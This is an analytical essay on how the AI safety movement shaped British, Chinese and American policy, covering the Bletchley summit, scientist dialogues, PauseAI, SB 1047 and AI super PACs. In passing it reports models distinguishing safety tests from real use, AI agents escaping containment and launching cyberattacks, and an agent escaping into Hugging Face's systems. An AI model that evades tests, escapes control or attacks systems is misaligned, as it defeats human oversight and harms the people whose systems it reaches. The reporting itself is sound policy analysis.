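Other details fit Haas's theory less well. The advisers Sunak met in May ran companies, and none of them had to give up much at Bletchley, where the testing was voluntary. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He also had his own reasons for holding the summit. In June he had told a technology conference that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", which would bring prestige and perhaps investment. The government accepted the experts' account of the danger and chose a remedy that suited it. The theory allows for this, but the experts would look more powerful if ministers had accepted something they disliked.

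### What the experts agreed on

The extinction statement shows very little agreement beyond its one sentence. It named neither a cause nor a policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Altman wanted to keep building more powerful systems, and other signatories thought this was the danger. In the 17 expert interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, many gave the traditional answer that the main threat was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. But the interviewer heard more opposition to the standard views than expected, and found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might guess.

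AI safety as a whole barely qualifies as an epistemic community by Haas's four criteria. Its members want to avoid catastrophe, as most people do, but they disagree about how it would happen and what governments should do.

A smaller group inside it, the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities, qualifies more easily. They broadly agree that testers can measure some of these abilities before release, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks. They have common methods for doing so and want governments to use them. Their place in AI safety is roughly that of the Keynesians in economics, and the British institute does largely what they recommended. PauseAI's position resembles that of SANE, which shared the arms controllers' fear of nuclear war but wanted a different remedy.

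Adler's case suggests that a community can influence governments without full agreement, since his arms controllers belonged to several factions. Cross's main hypothesis, however, is that cohesive communities are more persuasive, because officials trust a profession whose members agree. The events of 2023 suggest that cohesion mattered less than she expected, as a divided field obtained the world's first state institute for AI safety within a year of ChatGPT's release. But the field obtained testing, which most of its members agreed on, and not the disputed proposals of a pause or a licensing law. So Cross may be right that agreement on a particular policy helps experts win it, even if she is wrong about the importance of cohesion across a whole community.

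### A forecast from 2020

In February 2020, when few governments were paying much attention to AI, Belfield (2020) asked in *Activism by the AI Community* how long experts' influence over AI policy would last. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so belonged to the community he was describing. He defined that community broadly, including researchers who campaigned against autonomous weapons and the Google employees whose protests led the company not to renew a Pentagon contract.

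Belfield took five conditions for expert influence from Cross, who had condensed them from a summary of other scholars' studies. The conditions are better read as a checklist than as a tested theory, because nobody had shown how much each one matters or what happens when they conflict. Belfield thought that all five favoured the AI community in 2020 and that most would continue to.

The issue has to be uncertain and politically important. Belfield expected some of the novelty to wear off but thought that jumps in AI capability might keep creating new problems for policymakers. He gave language models as an example, almost three years before ChatGPT. This was a good prediction. AI has advanced so fast since 2023 that officials have had little time to get used to one generation of models before the next arrives.

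Experts also need access to policymakers. Belfield saw no sign that policymakers were losing interest, and in Britain experts kept their access after Labour won the July 2024 election. The new government kept the institute, and in 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had previously worked at OpenAI, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. But people with other priorities have access too, and sometimes the same person works on both safety and those priorities. Clifford, who had helped to prepare the summit, later wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which is mostly about economic growth.

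Cross's term "policy field coherence" covers whether respected numerical data exist, whether the issue concerns natural rather than social systems, and whether the experts' norms and aims fit those of existing institutions. AI is neither natural nor purely social, and Belfield counted its technical side in the experts' favour. There are no data on extinction, but tests of AI's hacking ability do produce data, which probably helped the testers more than anyone else in AI safety. The experts' aims fitted existing institutions better after February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. States have long had budgets, secrets and staff for security, so an institute that presents AI as a security problem asks ministers for less change than one that asks them to slow an industry down.

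Experts have the most influence at an early or technical stage of policymaking. Belfield expected this advantage to fade as the terms of debate became fixed and AI became caught up in wider political beliefs. It has faded for legislation. The Bletchley summit required no vote in any parliament. Labour then promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but a year after the election it had not introduced a bill. Haas reports a related limit from John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl". By 2026 there were marches about AI in London, and few AI questions remained outside politics.

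Finally, experts must be credible and more united than their competitors. Belfield was least sure about this condition. He thought that the network in favour of working with the military, for example, might prove more cohesive than its opponents. The AI community divided over much more than weapons. Just before the summit, more than a hundred organisations, experts and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, signed a letter to Sunak complaining that the summit had pushed aside the workers and communities most affected by AI.

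Belfield concluded that the window of influence "may be shrinking" but was unlikely to close. This describes Britain well, in that experts can still shape what the state tests for but have much less power over what Parliament makes companies do. That may be the usual result when experts persuade a government that a danger is real but the remedy would hurt somebody powerful.

### Rival experts and the fear of a monoculture

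When experts disagree, governments can choose which ones to listen to. *From Coded Bias to Existential Threat*, a 2022 paper by the political scientist Hendrik Schopmans, examines how experts frame AI as a problem for governments, and its title names two of the rival frames. An official who adopts the first will want audits of hiring software, while one who adopts the second will want tests for loss of control, and both can truthfully say they are following expert advice.

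The disagreement has lasted, and in *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the assumptions behind warnings of existential risk and concluded that the speculation was getting in the way of regulating present harms. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how people and institutions actually use AI. This would be good advice if the worst outcome were remote, but most people on the taskforce's side thought it was not, and the speed of AI progress since then has made their view easier to defend.

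Ahmed's research group at Princeton studied how one of these frames had become so prominent. In the spring of 2022, its members began by identifying the research, fellowships and institutions that AI safety's donors were funding, and then described what the money had produced. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in First Monday, they analysed four sites: online forums together with career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building a community and producing knowledge strengthen each other in this field, where a student may find friends, a career and a standard of evidence in the same place.

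Forecasting shows how this can work. Donors pay people to predict when a model will reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. According to Ahmed, when a model reaches that score earlier than predicted, some in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than the work to make it safe, and so as a reason to spend more on safety research. This inference is reasonable provided that they would also treat a later-than-predicted result as a reason to spend less.

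The study begins with funded projects, so everything it examines has a donor behind it. To learn how much the donors mattered, researchers would also need to look at people who did similar work without grants, or who applied for grants and were turned down.

Ahmed worries more broadly about what she calls an epistemic monoculture. Computer scientists speak of an algorithmic monoculture when many companies build their products on the same few AI models and so inherit the same faults. Ahmed asks whether the ideas behind AI safety could spread in a similar way and crowd out other views, making it seem less urgent to fix problems such as discriminatory hiring tools. She described the Bletchley summit, her main example, as looking to dangers hundreds of years away. This is wrong about many of its advisers. Hogarth and Bengio, for example, were worried about the coming years and decades.

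The worry that work on severe risks crowds out work on discrimination has some merit. Britain created a well-funded institute for severe risks and nothing comparable for discrimination, and in 2025 it excluded bias from the institute's work. However, data protection and equality regulators kept their existing powers over biased systems, while before 2023 nobody in government had the job of testing whether a model might escape human control. An official who thought both problems equally serious could still have put the new money into the one that no agency covered.

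### Who paid for the authority

Many of the people who advised Sunak's government on AI had a financial interest in its decisions. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei led companies that hoped to sell the technology. Hogarth held shares in Anthropic and agreed to give up such holdings when he took the job. The Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals' parent organisation had both received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had also invested in Anthropic.

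Cross argues that experts keep their authority only while their policy goals come from their expertise. By that standard these ties are damaging, but they don't prove that the advice was insincere. Haas describes atmospheric scientists employed by a chemical company who stuck to their findings about the ozone layer against the company's immediate interests. Their conduct suggests that asking whether advice would harm the employer is a better test than asking who pays the adviser. Voluntary testing does a company little harm, but requiring a licence to build the most powerful models could do a lot. Altman asked American senators for such a requirement in May 2023, but critics replied that licences would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, so even a company's boldest proposal is hard to interpret.

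Hinton and Bengio are much stronger evidence that ideas mattered. They had built their reputations over decades of neural-network research, with money from universities, Canadian public funders and, in Hinton's case, Google. AI safety's donors had not made them famous and could not have paid Hinton to change his mind. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and said recent progress had persuaded him that machines might surpass people much sooner than he had thought.

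Their authority does not settle whether AI is dangerous, because someone can know how to build a neural network without knowing whether it will kill everybody. Haas cites an old observation that scientists' influence often extends beyond the subjects they trained in. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear of extinction is badly mistaken. Researchers in general fall somewhere between them. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. That figure does not support the claim that experts expect catastrophe, but it is far too high for a minister to ignore.

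Donors' money helped AI safety use this authority when it came. For years the field had tested its ideas mostly on its own forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building a separate intellectual world, its researchers escaped academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Haas's definition requires only that a community agree on its own tests of validity, and the forums met that requirement. But officials also have to recognise the community's members as experts, and few ministers would see a respected LessWrong contributor as one. Donors paid for research positions, published papers, prizes at academic conferences and organisations with results to show, all of which ministers would recognise.

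Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that carried the Princeton study, make a more radical claim about money. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes them as arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. If so, money shapes expert authority itself, and the companies' money must matter far more than the donors' because there is so much more of it. This is a plausible account of which research gets done. It explains the events of 2023 less well, because the companies' wealth came from building AI faster, and their most famous scientist felt he had to resign before he could warn against it.

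Haas's theory therefore helps explain why an argument can be available and well funded for years without moving a government, a point that both sides of the ideas-versus-money dispute tend to leave out. Donors had been paying for AI safety research since 2015, and the risk was in a British strategy document by 2021, but ministers acted only after AI had visibly improved and scientists they already trusted had repeated the argument. Without the donors, Hinton would still have given his warning and newspapers would have printed it, but Hogarth would have had far fewer people ready to hire.

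## How AI safety spread across borders

Hinton and Bengio, whose warnings strongly influenced British ministers in 2023, both lived in Canada. Causes often gain from foreign connections like this, and political scientists use the concept of a transnational advocacy network to explain how activists use them. Such a network consists of activists, experts, foundations and officials in several countries who exchange information and promote a shared cause. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink developed the concept in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), mostly from campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. Shared values unite the members of these networks, whereas members of Haas's epistemic communities must also share beliefs about cause and effect.

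Most of these networks have little power of their own, and Keck and Sikkink found that they rely on four tactics. Information politics means getting credible facts quickly to people who can use them. Symbolic politics means choosing an event or image that makes a distant situation easy to grasp. Leverage politics means persuading a more powerful group, such as a government that gives aid, to apply pressure on the network's behalf. Accountability politics means holding the powerful to promises they have already made. PauseAI tried this last tactic in June 2025, when it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking voluntary safety commitments it had signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

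The best-known part of the theory is the "boomerang", in which activists whose own government ignores or represses them appeal to allies abroad. Those allies then get foreign governments or international bodies to press the government at home. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes this route as local-international-local. One of Keck and Sikkink's main cases is Argentina under military rule. Relatives of people the regime had abducted could get no answers, so they took their testimony to human rights groups abroad. The United States cut military aid, and in 1979 the generals let in a regional human rights commission.

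Keck and Sikkink expected issues to spread across borders most easily when they involved bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short, clear causal chain leading to someone responsible. Human extinction involves bodily harm, but the causal chain to it from a training run in San Francisco is long and disputed. If Keck and Sikkink are right, AI safety should have spread across borders more easily among specialists, who are used to long chains of reasoning, than among activists.

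### Scientists who met before their governments did

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. The founders were Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto, which led scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet to discuss nuclear weapons.

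The meetings produce joint statements. The Beijing statement recommended red lines for AI developers, and the Shanghai statement dealt with AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended. At the fifth meeting, in London, the scientists asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports. Security officials in any country could accept that without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

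In this channel, people crossed the border first, and their meetings produced the documents. Western money probably helped arrange the meetings. AI safety donors support FAR.AI, which publishes *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants that includes Yao as a signatory at Oxford, Beijing and Venice. But a grant probably doesn't explain Yao's views, since he has a Turing Award and runs an institute at one of China's best universities.

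Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries backed the February 2026 edition, according to Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That edition found that models had learned to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. The report cites Chinese work, and China Daily welcomed its inclusion of China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The report has also informed Chinese work. Later in 2026, Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for security and strategy, proposed the report's three classes of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) as a framework for talks between the American and Chinese governments. It considered the remaining obstacles more political than technical.

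This is information politics, except that governments commissioned the information themselves. A Chinese official can therefore cite the report without seeming to side with a foreign pressure group. The experts' access has also kept growing. In September 2026, Bengio described AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks on their own (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

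### Institutes and summits after Bletchley

Officials copied one another faster than scientists could have persuaded them one by one. What spread was the idea of a safety institute, a public body whose technical staff test AI models, and each government then funded its own. The American government announced its institute during the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had theirs by the end of 2024.

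The speed with which governments founded AI safety institutes suggests imitation. The United States followed Britain within days, before the British institute had any results to learn from. Some governments may have found the case for an institute convincing, and others may have wanted to take part in future meetings. When nine countries and the European Union formed a network of institutes in November 2024, a government without an institute had no obvious representative to send. China was not in the network. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, to June 2025, though CnAISDA had already circulated papers at the Paris summit that February.

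A government can copy an institution without sharing the fear that led others to create it. After the first international AI summit, the word "safety" no longer appeared in the summits' titles. Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in 2025, and New Delhi held an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. More countries took part, and extinction made up less of the discussion.

### PauseAI's national groups

Activists timed protests to coincide with official AI summits. PauseAI protested outside the Bletchley summit, then in several countries at once before the Seoul summit. For the Paris summit, it added protests in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its national leaders now include people in Nigeria, Romania, Serbia and Canada.

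AI safety also seems to have spread across borders through people first. About 60 volunteers from various countries trained together in London in June 2025. The German group went home and organised a petition that 150 professors signed. Another volunteer helped to pay for the next gathering, in Brussels. PauseAI's international organisation gives new chapters some start-up money, but somebody local has to want a chapter.

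The Brussels gathering, in February 2026, ended with a public conference at the European Parliament. The speakers included Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the European Union's AI Act through Parliament. Benifei argued that the act's code of practice could also cover AI systems that companies use only internally. Around the same time, PauseAI ran its first campaign across 12 national groups, according to da Rui and Fournes.

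On 14 November 2026, activists marched in six cities. The shared date is good evidence that organisers talk to each other, but weak evidence that activists in one country started the movement in another. Groups that formed separately, alarmed by the same AI models, could easily have agreed on a date. To test whether the movement spread through contact between activists or in response to AI progress, a researcher could compare the growth of chapters in countries that sent someone to the London training with growth in similar countries that did not.

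Money did not clearly cross borders first in any of the three channels. This counts somewhat against the view that donors built the field, at least outside the countries where it started. But donors had funded some of the people and organisations that later crossed borders, so their money may have mattered at that earlier stage.

### No true boomerang

In a true boomerang, activists shut out by their own government appeal to allies abroad, which leads to foreign pressure on that government. Nothing in the spread of AI safety so far fits this pattern.

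During the UN General Assembly in September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Civil society groups sometimes get one state to press another on their behalf, but this statement addressed every government at once, and no state is known to have done so for the groups behind it.

US Senator Bernie Sanders's meeting with Chinese and American scholars comes a little closer. According to Tsinghua AIIG, an institute for AI governance, Sanders told them that citizens in both countries expected their governments to work together on potentially catastrophic risks. But Sanders already has a vote in the legislature he wants to influence, and Beijing's support would probably have doomed his cause in Washington.

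PauseAI's Brussels conference reversed the boomerang pattern. Activists sought help from an international parliament, and Saskia Bricmont directed them back to the public.

The theory suggests why AI safety lacks boomerangs, in which activists enlist allies abroad to put pressure on their own government. The United States had leverage over Argentina's generals because they wanted American aid, but no foreign government has comparable leverage over the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. American and British activists also have less need for foreign pressure because they can lobby and march at home. Chinese activists might need it, but PauseAI lists no Chinese chapter, and since 2017 Chinese law has put foreign nonprofits under police supervision.

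### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan on the practical difficulties of governing AI worldwide (青原, 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that they might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI abilities usually attributed to systems improving themselves.

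Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Others may read it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. The warning is one sentence in a long essay, which doesn't call for a slowdown and proposes starting cooperation with uncontroversial projects such as disaster rescue. But the sentence was deliberate, since the editors kept it in a shortened version that the journal's website ran eleven days later (求是网, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026).

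The idea could have reached the journal from abroad in several ways. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, as MIRI notes, and helps lead CnAISDA with Yao. The *People's Daily* interviewed him about superintelligence in January 2026 (彭 and 曾, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). In September the *Global Times*, another Party newspaper, reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026).

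That opportunity doesn't prove that foreign work on AI safety influenced the essay, which cites none. By contrast, 余 (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column on a Chinese finance site that August, credited two Oxford institutes and the American report *Situational Awareness*. The column also used 智能爆炸 for "intelligence explosion", while *Qiushi* printed 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

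In July Xi Jinping had called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, in a speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Qing Yuan repeats that list almost word for word. The sentence about survival goes further than the quoted passage, and its source is unknown. A Party theorist has more reason to quote Xi than Oxford, so the lack of a footnote to Oxford proves little about whether its ideas had an influence.

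China also had its own reasons to worry about AI. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, notes that Beijing has been building a system of AI rules since 2022. Chinese officials therefore did not need foreigners to teach them to regulate, but a state can regulate algorithms for years without concluding that they might kill everyone. As late as June 2026, an essay in another Party journal (红旗文稿's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*) treated panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding and described AI as a tool of production. Five months later, *Qiushi* published the opposite view, though the two authors may simply have disagreed.

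Early drafts of the essay or a record of whom its author consulted would be the best evidence, but outsiders can see neither. The next best is the order in which Chinese institutions took up the warning. If foreign contact mattered most, the warning should appear first among scientists who attended the Dialogues, then in the bodies they lead, and only later in the Party press. If Chinese analysts reached it independently, it should follow Chinese test results and appear just as early in institutions with no such contacts. Researchers could also check whether Chinese texts repeat Western examples or mistakes.

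The known order of events fits foreign influence slightly better. Zeng signed the Western statements in 2023, and CnAISDA proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks in its Paris papers of February 2025. Xi began to mention early warning in his speeches afterwards. But under either explanation, scientists would probably notice a technical danger before Party theorists did. The events of 2026 make the two explanations even harder to tell apart, since everyone saw them. Tsinghua CISS, for example, cited an OpenAI agent's escape into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a reason for the two countries to cooperate.

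*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" in September, even as the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers must come to see AI safety as a domestic priority, as they did with climate change, rather than as a foreign demand. The most likely account is that foreign contact made the danger familiar to Chinese scientists, that the events of 2026 made it easier to discuss in the Party press, and that the Western proposal to slow down never took hold.

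### Whose concerns travel

The American commentator Noah Smith wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that China needed to be made "properly scared". Critics of the network suspect it of spreading rich countries' fears everywhere, including to places with more urgent problems. Qing Yuan makes a related complaint, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The other countries, which have little of the technology, also have little say in the rules.

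A UN consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a meeting in 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with things like computing power and skills. Most other groups put safety first. This suggests that advocates are focused on preventing harm, while states, most of which are not rich, want to build their own capacity. But "safety" in a UN submission can cover far more than extinction, and governments have an obvious reason to ask for resources.

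The complaint is also useful to China, though it can still be fair. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic campaign at the UN. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended China's AI conference in Shanghai in July, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

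PauseAI has chapters in Kenya and Nigeria, but its founders chose its demand in Europe before those chapters existed. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes a similar pattern, in which international organisations that are blocked at the international level start a campaign and then bring in local partners. It discusses how legitimate such campaigns are, since they don't begin with a local request. PauseAI would have a much better claim to speak for its Kenyan members if they could change its demand.

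The objection is a weaker reason to ignore the danger than to oppose a pause. An AI system that escaped human control would also endanger countries that had no part in building it, and their citizens have even less influence over the companies than Americans do. But Kenya's government, for example, could accept every argument that AI might cause extinction and still refuse a treaty that left today's AI powers permanently ahead. To address this, PauseAI's British branch proposes letting any large enough group of countries veto the release of a superhuman system until those countries are promised a fair share of the benefits.

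## California's SB 1047, the super PACs and the organised opposition to AI safety

A treaty to halt the most advanced AI would cost American AI companies and their investors a fortune, and some of them have organised against much milder rules. Sociologists use the term "countermovement" for an organised effort that opposes a movement's aims and interacts with that movement. In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg gave three conditions for one to appear: the movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies.

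Meyer and Staggenborg's main example is American abortion politics. Opponents of abortion organised in large numbers after the Supreme Court recognised a right to it in 1973. They could not overrule the Court, so they turned to Congress, which in 1976 stopped federal health insurance for the poor from paying for most abortions. Supporters of abortion rights, many of whom had relaxed after their victory, then had to organise again. Each side keeps changing the other's opportunities and tactics, and a side that loses in one arena looks for another. Meyer and Staggenborg thought a partial victory was most likely to provoke opposition, because nobody needs to fight a movement that has failed and a complete victory leaves opponents little hope.

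### From a Twitter joke to a manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among mostly anonymous Twitter users. Its name is a play on effective altruism. The best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos", and in December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was starting a computer chip company. He argued that the growth of intelligence follows from the laws of thermodynamics, and that people should speed it up.

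In 2022, when e/acc appeared, the AI safety movement had not got any laws passed, but it had the Future Fund's money, jobs at the leading AI companies and some prestige among the young engineers e/acc hoped to reach. E/acc therefore came after the movement's first success only if money and status count as success.

The opposition of Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is easier to explain as a reaction to the movement. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies and Beff Jezos among his patron saints. By then, famous scientists and a British prime minister had taken up the movement's main fear.

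*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects AI systems that surpass people to pursue goals of their own, gather resources and wipe out humanity, including whoever built them. It argues that governments should agree on an "off switch" before it is too late. Andreessen thinks that everything good comes from growth, and that markets are how people take care of strangers. His heroes are entrepreneurs, and he sees regulators and sceptics as standing in their way. He often dismisses critics as Luddites or communists.

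Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that both accounts treat AI's course as fixed in advance, which leaves governments only extreme choices. This overstates MIRI's position, since MIRI asks for an off switch and so evidently thinks somebody could still use it. They also chose a single text for each camp, and MIRI is more radical than most of AI safety. As Brennan pointed out, both sides believe AI is important, but each thinks the other's policy would kill people on an enormous scale. (Andreessen calls deaths that faster AI progress could have prevented "a form of murder".) These beliefs make compromise harder than if the two sides disagreed only about the cost of regulation.

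### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, which at the time meant the next generation of the largest systems. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

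The state senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, before the large campaign against it that summer. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator rallied company founders, and Meta, Google and OpenAI also objected. Several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

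The industry failed to stop the amended bill in the legislature, where both houses passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that a law based on a model's size could miss smaller models used in dangerous settings and give the public a false sense of security. This is a real weakness in the bill, but the objection was also convenient for a governor whose state depends on technology companies for tax revenue. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, mostly on narrower subjects such as deepfakes, so he was not against regulating AI in general.

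### State laws and the attempts to override them

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. Wiener used the group's work in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to undergo audits or build in a way to shut a model down. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after narrowing it to resemble California's. So opponents failed to prevent regulation but had a good deal of influence over its contents.

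Opponents of state AI laws had already tried to block them through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December, and President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

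AI safety groups lobbied against the ban, but they could not have won over 99 senators on their own. State attorneys general, children's charities and musicians worried about imitations of their voices all had their own reasons to defend state laws. AI safety was also not the ban's main target. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, a concern closer to AI ethics, and states were considering hundreds of other bills.

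Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the ban. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state rules and punishing the politicians who push them.

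| Opponents' step | What had happened shortly before | Did opposition follow success? |
|---|---|---|
| First e/acc posts, 2022 | Large grants and jobs at AI companies, but no laws | Only if money and status count |
| Andreessen's manifesto, October 2023 | Extinction statement in May, British taskforce turns to safety by September | Yes |
| Campaign against SB 1047, summer 2024 | State senate passes the bill in May | Yes |
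| Ten-year ban on state laws, May 2025 | Veto of SB 1047 in September 2024, Colorado's discrimination law | Not AI safety's success |
| Leading the Future, August 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act in June, the ban fails in July | Yes |

The order of events mostly fits Meyer and Staggenborg's account. But AI companies were becoming far more valuable in these years, so their investors had more to protect whether or not AI safety was succeeding. The attempted ban fits this simpler explanation better, since it came after AI safety had lost its most important bill, when the industry was lobbying against state laws of every kind.

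### What the super PACs bought in 2026

Leading the Future borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the crypto super PAC Fairshake built up a huge fund in 2024, used it to punish candidates who wanted strict rules, and gave to friendly candidates in both parties. Andreessen Horowitz had been one of Fairshake's main donors, so the same investors were reusing a tactic that had worked for them in crypto and had not originated in AI safety.

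AI safety's supporters copied Leading the Future. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, started in November 2025 to counter it. Both have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit tied to Public First. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This restricts the nonprofit less than it appears to, because a group whose other costs are covered can raise money for elections more easily.

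Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The fund launched with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By the spring of 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

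Yet the safety side spent more on candidates. Gage reports that groups favouring safety rules had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, and their opponents $27.9 million. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) puts the combined total slightly higher, at $79 million across 68 seats. Even if Leading the Future spent all of the $27.9 million, that and its remaining cash would total less than $50 million, far below the $140 million it had claimed. Unpaid pledges, running costs and advertising that named no candidate could explain the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

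The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Leading the Future attacked Bores partly for his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. The group was founded to promote AI, and it presumably chose that subject because it expected an argument about AI to lose votes.

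Bores finished second. Leading the Future wanted his defeat to deter other politicians, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so other candidates had little reason to think the subject was politically dangerous. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate has a motive to say this, but what the industry did and said afterwards supports him. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

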